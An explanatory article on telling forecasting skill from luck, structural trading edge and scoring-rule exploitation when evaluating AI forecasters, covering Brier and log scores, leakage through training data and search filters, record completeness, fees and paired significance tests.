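# Telling skill from luck and rule exploitation in evaluations of AI forecasters

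## Forecast scores, market returns and what counts as skill

AI forecasters are systems, built around large language models, that give probabilities for future events such as an election result, an inflation figure or a minister's departure. To show that their systems work, some makers cite scores in forecasting tournaments, and others cite profits on prediction markets (exchanges where people trade contracts on the outcome of events) or returns on stocks. Good probabilities can produce any of these results, but so can other factors, and an evaluator has to determine which were responsible.

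The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) repeats claims by two founders of forecasting companies. One said his AI "had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi", a regulated American prediction market, "over seven months". The other said his company was "beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio", which bets on some stocks and against others so that a general rise or fall cancels out. Alexander acknowledged that the stock result could be luck, noted that the same company reported similar margins on prediction markets, and said he believed both founders.

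Other accounts describe the same results differently. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, gives the Kalshi profit as roughly $1.9 million. He is an interested party because he led the first investment round in Preseen, the company concerned, yet his account is the more modest one. He credits the money to the founder, Theo Summer, trading before the company existed, and does not mention an AI in that sentence. For stocks, FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* describes a paper portfolio, a list of hypothetical holdings with no money invested. The company drew it up on August 5, 2025 from forecasts for the whole S&P 500, and by May 2026 reported an annualized alpha (explained below) of 21%.

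A 57,000-fold gain on Kalshi could have several explanations. The trader may have repeatedly had better probabilities than the market. He may have staked most of his balance each time and won, in which case it matters how many other people started with $35 and lost it. He may have made the money by quoting prices and earning the difference between the buying and selling prices, or by using contract terms that other traders had misread. It is unclear how many of the decisions an AI made. The section on trading profits covers how likely such a run is by chance.

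The stock-market returns may also have explanations other than skill. Nine months is a short period, and a single starting date provides only one sample. A portfolio that buys "undervalued" companies and sells "overvalued" ones may simply hold cheap stocks when cheap stocks are doing well, which a simple rule could have achieved without any forecast. Returns from paper trades also exclude trading costs unless someone subtracts them. The company may also have tried other portfolios. The section on stock-picking discusses the test.

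### What an AI forecaster does

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose model with a search tool and a fixed procedure, which developers call a scaffold or harness. The in-house bots at Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for bots and people, are a simple example. Each bot makes one internet search and then gives its model a prompt of about thirty lines. The prompt asks for the time left until the answer is known, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to No, a scenario that leads to Yes, and finally a probability. The bot does this five times and submits an aggregate. The bot that used OpenAI's o3 placed second among 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025.

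Commercial systems do more research. FutureSearch runs six research agents in parallel on each Kalshi question, each with a different brief, such as the current situation, how often similar events have happened, or what other forecasters think. When Alexander asked the company's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, it took five minutes, cost $8 and gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, because the question won't be settled until 2040 and forecasters who read the same sources can make the same mistake.

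Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight models on 287 questions with and without search, and all eight forecast better with it. In November 2026, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that specialized systems were about six months ahead of the plain models.

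Metaculus lets bot makers change their bots during a tournament, so a bot's score for the season may come from several different systems rather than one fixed system.

### Scoring a probability

Alexander points out that a hit rate such as "85% right" is not very informative, because it depends on how hard the questions were. In Metaculus' spring 2025 tournament, 80% of the yes/no questions resolved as No, so a program that always answered No would have had an 80% hit rate on them.

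The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 on any set of questions. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a perfect score is zero and all others are negative. It penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if not.

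Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true probability. Many rules that look sensible are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of scoring each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The table repeats that calculation and adds the Brier score.

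| Reported chance of a six | Probability given to the outcome (higher is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 | 0.153 |
| 17% (the true chance) | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.139 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 | 0.157 |

Forecasters can improve their expected score by understating the chance under the naive rule, but they do best by reporting it honestly under the other two. For the Brier score, if the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, rearrange as (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term depends only on the event, so the expected penalty is lowest when p equals q and rises by the square of any departure in either direction.

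This guarantee holds only on average. If a single question settles Yes, a forecast of 99% scores better than one of 80% even if 80% was the correct probability, so bold forecasters can look more skilled than they are over a short record.

The Brier score splits into parts that answer different questions about a forecaster. Sort the forecasts into bins, say all those near 10%, all those near 20%, and so on. Then, exactly if the forecasts within each bin are identical and approximately otherwise,

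Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all questions that settled Yes. Forecasters cannot change it. Calibration error is the squared gap between a bin's average forecast and the share of its questions that settled Yes, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between the bin's Yes share and b, averaged in the same way. It measures how well the forecasts separate questions that settle Yes from those that settle No.

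FutureSearch publishes this split for five agents on Bench to the Future 2, its own set of 1,417 questions about events that had already settled. The agents researched the questions in a frozen collection of web pages. FutureSearch calls resolution "refinement".

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
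| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Every row implies an uncertainty of about 0.20, which means that about 28% or 72% of the events happened. A program that knew this share and gave it as every answer would have perfect calibration, no resolution and a Brier score of 0.20. The Grok agent is nearly as well calibrated as the leader but scores much worse, because its probabilities are only about half as good at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Good calibration by itself is therefore weak evidence of skill. A forecaster can also manufacture it, which is a form of scoring-rule exploitation.

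By the same arithmetic, a Brier score means little without a reference forecast. Forecasting skill here means the ability to give probabilities closer to the truth than a stated reference, on questions that have not yet settled. The reference could be a flat 50%, the historical frequency, a crowd of people or a market price, and the choice affects how skilled a forecaster appears. Wang and colleagues found that their best agent had about 31% less squared error than a flat 50% forecast. But on the 54 questions with a matching market on Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based prediction market, the best three agents scored only slightly better than the market price.

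### From probability to profit

A yes/no contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who puts the chance at 85% should value the contract at 85 cents and expects to profit on average by buying below that price or selling above it. These trades move the price toward the traders' collective estimate, so a price of 59 cents implies a probability of about 59%.

Prices only approximate probabilities, partly because of fees, money tied up for months and the gap between buying and selling prices. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) also finds that contracts at 30 cents or less lost money for their buyers on average, while those at 40 cents or more made money. This is the favorite-longshot bias known from horse racing, in which bettors overpay for unlikely outcomes and underpay for likely ones. Prices are still a demanding benchmark. Fortune (2026) reported on a working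 paper that found Kalshi's predictions of Federal Reserve decisions on par with professional forecasts, although much of Kalshi's advantage in accuracy came from the September 2024 meeting alone.

Profit depends on the price at entry as much as on the forecast. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* describes a simulated $100,000 portfolio of Kalshi contracts from February 2026. For one contract, the market gave OpenAI a 59% chance of having a top-ranked AI model that year, and FutureSearch's system gave 85%. Someone who buys Yes at 59 cents gains 41 cents if the event happens and loses 59 cents if it doesn't. If 85% is right, the average profit is 26 cents per contract, or 44% of the stake. At a price of 90 cents, a buyer would lose 5 cents on average with the same forecast. When the forecast is below the price, the trader buys No instead, and the average profit is the price minus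 the forecast.

FutureSearch argued that such a portfolio would measure accuracy unambiguously, since it rises if the forecasts beat the market and falls if they do not. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov disagree, because profit also depends on timing, stake size and appetite for risk. They cite an experiment in which six language models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged about 1%, a gap that is hard to attribute to the models' judgment.

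FutureSearch's portfolio shows how returns can depend on more than the quality of the forecasts. FutureSearch disagreed most with the market on the number of SpaceX launches, by 39 percentage points, but invested only $60 because almost nobody was offering contracts at that price. Four of its 24 positions, holding about 31% of the invested money, were on the Texas Senate race and favored Jasmine Crockett over James Talarico for the Democratic nomination. That one primary could determine whether the portfolio made or lost money that month, however good the other twenty forecasts were.

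### Peer and head-to-head scores

Tournaments often compare forecasters with one another instead of with a price. Metaculus computes a peer score by subtracting each other entrant's log score on a question from the forecaster's own, averaging the differences and multiplying by 100. Suppose three entrants give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that then happens. Their peer scores are +49, +6 and −55, which add up to zero, as peer scores do on every question.

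A score of zero therefore means average for that field, not an absence of skill. A forecaster who comfortably beats a flat 50% may score zero or below against professionals, while one who only repeats historical frequencies may score well against careless bots. In Metaculus' tournaments, one in-house bot kept running on GPT-4o with nearly the same prompt while newer models entered. It placed 4th in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 in later tournaments. The model and its news source changed slightly over that year, and ranks depend on the number of entrants, but a fall that steep mostly reflects stronger competition.

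In tournaments, Metaculus adds up an entrant's peer scores and counts a skipped question as 0, so a bot that skipped most questions can also end up with a total near zero. On a yes/no question, by contrast, a 50% forecast earns a Metaculus baseline score of zero, so zero on that measure does mean no better than chance.

A head-to-head score is the same calculation for two participants. In spring 2025, Metaculus compared the median forecast of the ten best bots with that of ten professional forecasters. On 55 yes/no questions, the bots' average head-to-head score was −14.8. Converted back from the logarithmic scale, this means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 14% lower than the professionals did (a relative difference, not 14 percentage points).

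### Standard error, t-statistic, p-value and alpha

Over all 93 questions in that contest, including numerical and multiple-choice ones, the bots averaged −20.03. Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −28.63 to −11.41, which implies a standard error of about 4.3. The standard error describes how much the average would typically move if the forecasters answered another set of questions of the same size and kind. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, here about −4.6. Metaculus reports a p-value of 0.00001, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real difference between the teams. These figures assume that the questions are independent of one another.

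A p-value is calculated on the assumption that only luck was at work, so it can't be read as the probability that the result was luck.

Comparing two forecasters is more precise when both answer the same questions. In FutureSearch's newer benchmark, the company's own system scored 0.116 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, with confidence intervals that largely overlap. But the question-by-question difference between them has a p-value below 0.001. Hard questions raise both scores, and subtracting one score from the other on each question removes that shared variation.

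In investing, alpha is the average return left after an analyst subtracts the return explained by exposure to the market and other factors. A factor is a common source of return that a simple rule can capture. Suppose a portfolio earns 15% a year more than cash while the market earns 10% more than cash. If the portfolio moves half as much as the market and has no other exposures, the market explains 5 percentage points of its return, and alpha is the other 10. The estimate of alpha depends on which factors the analyst includes.

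*Foresight Arena* and *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) instead use "alpha" to mean a forecaster's improvement on the market's Brier score. If the market price is 60%, the forecast is 80% and the event happens, this "alpha" is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. It involves no money and is closer to forecasting skill than to the investor's alpha. From here on, alpha always means the investment measure.

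### Skill, structural edge, exploitation and luck

The four main explanations of a good record are easiest to keep apart in small cases, all with invented numbers and no fees.

Suppose a skilled forecaster gives a 70% chance to each event in a class that the market prices at 60 cents, and 70% of them happen. Buying those contracts earns an average of 10 cents each, and keeps doing so on new questions as long as the prices stay wrong.

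A structural edge is profit that recurs but needs no judgment about the particular event. A trader who offers to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 52 makes 4 cents on each matched pair, whatever the outcome. *Polymarket-v1 Database* finds that a very small group of such market makers supplies most of the standing offers on Polymarket. Stock funds can have a structural edge too. A study summarized in Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?* found that an earlier generation of AI-run funds did better than human-run ones because they traded less (a turnover of 31% against 72%) and so had lower costs. Their risk-adjusted returns were not significant.

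Exploitation means using the rules to raise a score or rank without giving better probabilities. *Scoring Rules* gives the example of a contest that scores people against the community's average forecast, which encourages them to answer only where they think they know more than the community. Suppose an entrant beats the community's Brier score by an average of 0.05 on 20 questions and matches it on another 180. Answering only those 20 questions instead of all 200 raises the entrant's average margin from 0.005 to 0.05, even though the forecasts on the 20 are the same.

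Luck is the part of a result that would not recur if the same forecaster faced new questions of the same kind. Suppose someone buys a contract for 6 cents that pays $1 if an event happens, and the true chance of the event is 6%. If it happens, the buyer's profit is nearly sixteen times the stake, but the expected profit on the next such purchase is zero.

Real records combine forecasting skill with other factors. A market maker with good probabilities will also quote better prices, and its account will show only the total profit or loss. FutureSearch placed 1st of 203, 5th of 234, 7th of 304 and 17th of 407 in four successive two-week bot contests in the autumn of 2026. Luck and the growing field both affected those ranks, and the ranks alone are not enough to separate their effects from skill.

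Whether a structural edge should count as skill depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An investor deciding whether to fund a trading system wants recurring profit, and profit from the gap between prices is as good as any other if it continues with larger stakes and new competitors. But a system that profits from that gap is no use to a ministry that wants the probability of a coup. Preseen sells probabilities, so profit on Kalshi matters to its customers only to the extent that it came from better forecasts.

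## Checking that the record is complete and free of leaked answers

Before testing whether a forecaster's record beats chance, an evaluator has to check that the record is complete and that the forecaster had no leaked information about the outcomes. Standard errors and p-values don't correct for either problem, and a larger sample only makes a result based on leaked information look more certain.

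### When the outcome became knowable

The best proof of when a forecast was made is a copy submitted to a third party, such as a tournament or an exchange, while the question was open. A developer's own log is weaker evidence because the developer can edit it. A developer who wants to keep forecasts private can still prove their date by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the forecast file, and releasing the file later. Any change to the file would change the hash. But a developer could publish hashes of twenty different files and release only the best one, so the evaluator also needs to know how many hashes the developer published.

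A question's outcome may become knowable well before the question settles. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) describes a question on whether a new release would get a Metascore (an average of critics' reviews) above 90. Scores above that threshold appeared online the day after release, and the models raised their probabilities sharply while the market stayed below 50%. A model that reads a published score before traders do can make money, but this is weak evidence that it could have predicted the reviews.

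Questions can take months to settle, so developers often run backtests, in which they use questions that have already settled and try to restrict the system to information from before a cutoff date. Later information can still leak in through the model's training data, its search results or the choice of questions.

### Answers in the training data

Evaluators usually test a model only on events after its stated training cutoff, but stated cutoffs are unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it then described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. They concede that the model may have guessed the date, because newspapers were discussing the visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated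 cutoff or, more strictly, using only events after the model's release. Even the stricter rule fails if someone later adds recent facts to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, cites a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when it read companies' earnings calls from 2019. It also cites a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios (average return above cash divided by its variability) fell by 51 to 62% after the training cutoff, though some of that fall could reflect a harder market. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses a more direct test, estimating for each forecast how likely the model is to remember the outcome. It reports that a model's readings of headlines predicted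 stock returns better where this estimate was high, and that the link disappeared in 2024, after the model's cutoff.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found little sign that models had memorized answers. It tested six models without search on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. The four Claude models had slightly better Brier scores on the later questions than on the earlier ones, the opposite of what memorized answers would produce. But the study counts everything settled from June 30, 2025 as "post-cutoff", and three of the four models have later stated cutoffs, one as late as January 2026. The exception, Opus 4.1, also did better on the later questions (0.183) than on the earlier ones (0.211). Leakage through training evidently isn't always large, at least when a model sees only the question, though the two periods may have differed in difficulty.

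A more expensive remedy is to train a separate model for each cutoff date, using only earlier text. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares such models with counterparts also trained on later text. In a stock backtest, one model's Sharpe ratio rose from 3.20 to 3.65 when its training included the later text.

### Answers in search results

A system that searches the web can find the answer even if it wasn't in its model's training data. Developers commonly use a search engine's date filter to prevent this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 settled Metaculus questions, asking for pages from before each question opened. On Google, at least one page contained major information from after that date for 71% of questions, and a page gave the answer outright for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the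 figures were 81% and 55%.

The leaks took several forms. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, had entries through 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar linking to news of a launch in December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking the printed date would not have caught the leak. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which showed that none had started by 2024.

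El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.108 with the badly leaking pages, 0.242 with clean ones and 0.244 without any search, so the clean pages added almost nothing. The gap between leaking and clean pages would be smaller on a typical set of questions, since the researchers chose these for their leaks.

Search rankings can leak later information even after later pages are removed. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, probably because the engine ranks old pages by what people now find important. The first version of FutureSearch's Bench to the Future had a milder form of this problem because it used today's Google ranking to choose among its frozen pages.

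Tao and colleagues avoided both problems by saving search results while the questions were open. Every two days from September 14, 2026, they recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi. The saved results also let them measure how badly date filters fail. For 60 questions that had since settled, they repeated two searches from the last collection using the date filters of three of the services. The fourth, Parallel, had no filter for excluding later pages. A language model that knew the outcomes looked for leaks, and another, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made forecasts from each set of results.

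| Search results | Items containing later information | Questions whose results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the question was open | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered by date afterwards | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered by date afterwards | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered by date afterwards | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

Exa's filter removed results dated after the cutoff but let through undated ones, which made up 61% of what it returned. Of the results from Serper, which supplies Google's, 12% were still dated after the cutoff. Tavily gives no dates, so nobody can check its filter. The few apparent leaks in the saved results were mostly facts already public at the time or mistakes by the judging model.

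The scores of 0.137 and 0.080 are better than the market's 0.176, but that comparison is loose because the market's score covers all 144 scored questions instead of these 60. The comparison with 0.224 doesn't have this problem, because the model and the questions were the same. A backtest that relied on a date filter can therefore make an ordinary forecaster look better than the market, and an evaluator should disregard it unless the developer saved the search results at the time.

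### Results on evidence saved in advance

No model beat the market when given the saved evidence. The four main models, all released before the first question opened, had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244 at the last collection. Without evidence, all four did worse than forecasting 50% on every question. The models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market price but had about half its resolution.

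Tao and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could make money in a simulation that charged Kalshi's fee and half the gap between buying and selling prices. Whenever a model's forecast differed from the price by more than 5 percentage points, the simulation bought $1 of the side the model favored. Selling at the next collection lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, a statistically significant loss for three of the four models. Holding to settlement lost 4 to 6 cents, but the confidence intervals included gains of about 20 cents. When Gemini saw the prices and chose its own trades, it lost 5 cents, also not a significant loss. A trial of this size could easily fail to detect a modest advantage.

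The models could read only what the fixed searches returned. When they did much worse than the market, public information they missed explained nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. A system that researches more thoroughly, such as FutureSearch's, might do better. Nearly three quarters of the questions were about sports and culture, and all the questions came from a single two-week batch.

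### A frozen archive and a frozen price

In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each search has a cutoff, which can be any date the archive covers, and the database returns only documents created before it. The benchmark uses the Polymarket price at the cutoff, so it can compare a model with traders who had the same public information.

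On 216 settled markets, access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching helped on sports and awards but hurt on entertainment, where most questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs do not, and models without search usually predicted No. Models with search found fans' enthusiasm and treated it as evidence that the song would reach number one.

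The design blocks late documents, but answers can leak in other ways. It can't remove outcomes from a model's memory, so Ye and colleagues used only models that predate the questions. They also knew the outcomes when they chose the questions. A language model rated the archive's evidence for each market on a scale built around support for the actual outcome, and they kept the markets where it rated the evidence as strong. This probably favors a forecaster that reads the archive. The rating model was Qwen3-32B, which then gained the most. They also balanced the Yes and No outcomes, although 83% of the original markets had settled No. Most cutoffs fall on the archive's last day, so the test covers few long-range forecasts. The published results give no Brier score for the market price, so it's unclear whether any model beat it.

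### Questions that give away their answers

A question's presence in the test can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 backtest of settled questions, the answer must be No. Similarly, if a question about whether something will happen before 2036 had settled by 2024, the answer must be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this problem. An evaluator can prevent it by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

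Questions that developers write from news reports after the event have a related fault, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set, simple classifiers were right more than 80% of the time by picking up patterns in the questions. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand.

The rest of the catalogue is about how to interpret scores that are free of leaks. A model that finds the crowd's forecast can copy it, so matching the crowd doesn't prove independent skill. When questions share a common cause, such as an election, an entrant can score well by betting everything on one result, as a later section explains. Benchmarks also lean toward the subjects that each site's users like, and average Brier scores depend on the mix of questions. In an invented example from the paper,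 half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips averages 0.125. One that gives every rare event 5% but improves its coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, which is better.

Paleka and colleagues argued that these faults made published results hard to trust, but they had no proof that the faults had inflated any result.

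### Missing entries, questions and versions

A complete record includes the attempts that failed. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, backtested 32 trading methods on 2025 prices, moved the best of each type to simulated trading on an exchange, and then gave real money to the best of those. The method with the highest backtest return, 72%, lost 9% in simulated trading the following summer while bitcoin gained 30%. The study reports every stage, but someone who saw only the real-money accounts would not know that they were chosen from 32 methods. Commercial forecasters may likewise have closed accounts, unnamed tournament entries or abandoned portfolios. The evaluator needs to know how many there were to adjust for them, as a later section explains.

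Gaps within an entry also matter, whether the entrant chose to skip questions, which can raise a rank, or the answers were lost by accident. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1,152 usable answers on the later questions, while most other models had 1,502, because the program could not read 350 of its answers. The study compared each pair of models only on questions that both had answered. This makes the comparison fair, but Sonnet's average Brier score of 0.189 could still look too good if the missing answers were on hard questions. One check is to count each missing answer as a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25. This raises the average to 0.203.

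A model's name does not always identify the version that ran. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, reached four models through a service whose labels did not correspond to fixed versions, and the fifth model's name had no date. Vendors also update models without any action by the user. The evaluator should split the record at every known change of model, prompt or search source. Results from before a change are evidence about the old system, and they apply to the new one only if the change was minor.

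Rerunning the system later can't replace a log because the system may make different decisions. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which leading models made the same decision on identical inputs only 50 to 96% of the time.

### Deposits, fees and simulated trades

Deposits and withdrawals change an account's balance without changing its return. Suppose an account with no fees doubles from $1,000 to $2,000. The owner then adds $8,000, and the account loses 10%, ending at $9,000. The balance is nine times what it was at the start, but the owner has paid in $9,000 and made no profit. Multiplying the growth in the two periods (2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8) gives a return of 80%, which measures the trading decisions regardless of how much money was in the account. Checking the claim that $35 became $2 million on Kalshi therefore requires a list of deposits and withdrawals as well as the two balances.

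*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a better-documented case, the 57-day experiment in which six models lost money on Kalshi. Each model had its own $10,000 account, with no transfers between accounts, and the organizers checked balances against the exchange after every round of trading. They valued open positions at the bid, the price at which a buyer would take them immediately. Using the last trade or the midpoint would have raised the totals whenever few people were trading. However, the paper's best return, 6%, came from a newer model in three days of simulated trading, so it shouldn't be ranked with results from 57 days of trading real money.

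Fees can remove a small edge. In the formula that Tao and colleagues used for Kalshi, the fee for buying a contract at price c is 0.07 × c × (1 − c). At 50 cents the fee is 1.75 cents, so if the true probability is 51%, a trader who buys at that price and holds to settlement loses 0.75 cents per contract on average. Fu (2025), in *The New Quant*, recommends that trading studies also report turnover and capacity, the amount of money a strategy can trade before its own orders move the price.

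Some "net" returns leave out costs. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes a test by the trading firm Hygentra in which only 18% of positions were real orders. The firm simulated the rest using live prices and a fixed fee. It left out funding costs, the regular payments between the two sides of many crypto contracts, because its system does not record them reliably. Disclosing this is useful, but outsiders still cannot calculate the true net return.

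Simulated trades also need an assumption about whether anyone would have sold at the stated price. FutureSearch could bet only $60 on its largest disagreement with Kalshi because there were too few sellers, and a simulation that ignored this shortage could have bet thousands. Xue tested how much such assumptions matter by running twelve trading policies, five of them driven by language models, on the same artificial prices. In a volatile market with two assets, switching from immediate fills to delayed and sometimes partial ones moved every language-model policy up two to seven places in the rankings. The rankings were more stable in calm markets and with ten assets, though the estimates are imprecise. Each run had only twelve decisions, so changing one or two fills could alter a Sharpe ratio considerably.

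Replaying recorded offers is more realistic than assuming that trades execute at the last price. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) does this for prediction markets and includes fees, but its simulator leaves out delays and the reactions of other traders.

### Records to demand

Ren and colleagues rank a trading agent's own explanation as the weakest evidence and records from an exchange, a broker or a public blockchain as the strongest. None of the studies they reviewed kept everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The list below adapts their list to forecasters. The evaluator should get each item from an outside party when one has it.

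- Every forecast, with the time it was made and the time at which the outcome first became knowable.
- The exact wording and settlement rules of each question, when it was written, and who selected it and when.
- The search results and other inputs as the system received them, with the time of retrieval.
- The model's exact version, release date and stated training cutoff, together with the prompts, the settings and the date of every change.
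- All questions that the system could have answered, including those it skipped, failed on or saw cancelled, with the reason for each gap.
- All accounts, tournament entries and portfolios run by the same people, including those they closed or never announced.
- Account statements from the exchange or broker, showing deposits, withdrawals, fees, funding payments and every order, filled or not.
- The best buying and selling prices at the time of each forecast, and the number of contracts on offer.
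- Every occasion on which a person approved, changed or blocked a forecast or trade.
- For simulated trades, the rule that decided whether and at what price an order filled, with the results kept apart from real trades.

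## Testing a tournament score against chance

Once the record is complete and free of leaks, an evaluator can test whether one forecaster's lead over another is larger than luck would usually produce. The standard method is a paired test, which compares two forecasters, or a forecaster and a reference such as the market price, on the same questions.

### The paired test

The test uses a t-statistic, which is the average question-by-question difference in score divided by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. The table shows an invented example with five questions.

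| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 70% | 60% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2 | No | 20% | 30% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3 | No | 60% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 5 | No | 30% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

A leads by 0.04 on average. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.097, so the standard error is 0.097/√5 = 0.044 and the t-statistic is 0.9. Assuming independent questions and roughly normal differences, the p-value is about 0.41. Treating the two columns of scores as unrelated samples would give a larger standard error, 0.075, mostly because both did badly on question 3.

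### How many questions a test needs

Suppose every event in a contest has a true chance of 50%. One forecaster knows this and always answers 50%, while the other is always off by 10 percentage points, sometimes answering 40% and sometimes 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is always 0.25. The second's is 0.16 when the error points toward the outcome and 0.36 when it points away. The second's score minus the first's is therefore −0.09 or +0.11, each half the time. This difference has an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the noise on a single question is ten times the first forecaster's average advantage.

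A result is significant at the 5% level (two-sided) if the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in all. With n questions the standard error is 0.10/√n, so

n = (2.8 × 0.10 / 0.01)² = 784.

Halving the error to 5 points cuts the gain to a quarter (0.0025) but only halves the standard deviation (to 0.05), so the number of questions needed rises to 3,136. In general, when the true chance is q and the error is e, the gain is e² and the standard deviation is 2e√(q(1 − q)). Events with a true chance of 10% therefore need only about a third as many questions as events with a true chance of 50%, for the same error.

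These figures assume that the questions are independent and that one forecaster knows the true probabilities. Real comparisons are usually between two people or systems that are both wrong. If one says 45% and the other 60% when the true probability is 50%, the gain is 0.0075, three quarters of the earlier figure. But the two forecasts differ by 15 points, which raises the standard deviation to 0.15 and the number of questions needed to 3,136.

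Tournaments that compare bots with professionals have had about 100 shared questions. In the original example, a test with 99 questions would detect the difference about one time in six. The average difference would have to reach about 0.02, twice the true gain, to be significant, so every significant lead in the right direction would be an overestimate. A later section explains how to shrink such a lead.

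### Several questions about one event

The answers to different tournament questions often depend on the same cause. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, which set out a method before the first bot tournament had finished, gives the example of asking whether mpox will reach each of 15 countries. If the disease spreads, many of the answers will be Yes, and a forecaster who overestimated the chance of that will look good on most of the questions.

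If each event has m questions, and the score differences of any two questions about the same event have a correlation of r, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions. With five questions per event and a correlation of 0.5, it needs three times as many, which raises the 784 questions to about 2,350, on about 470 events. An evaluator who ignored this correlation and reported a t-statistic of 2.8 (p = 0.005) should have reported 1.6 (p = 0.11). The score differences can be unrelated even when the outcomes are related. For example, two forecasters who give nearly the same answers on an election may have only small, unrelated score differences, even though every outcome depends on the same vote.

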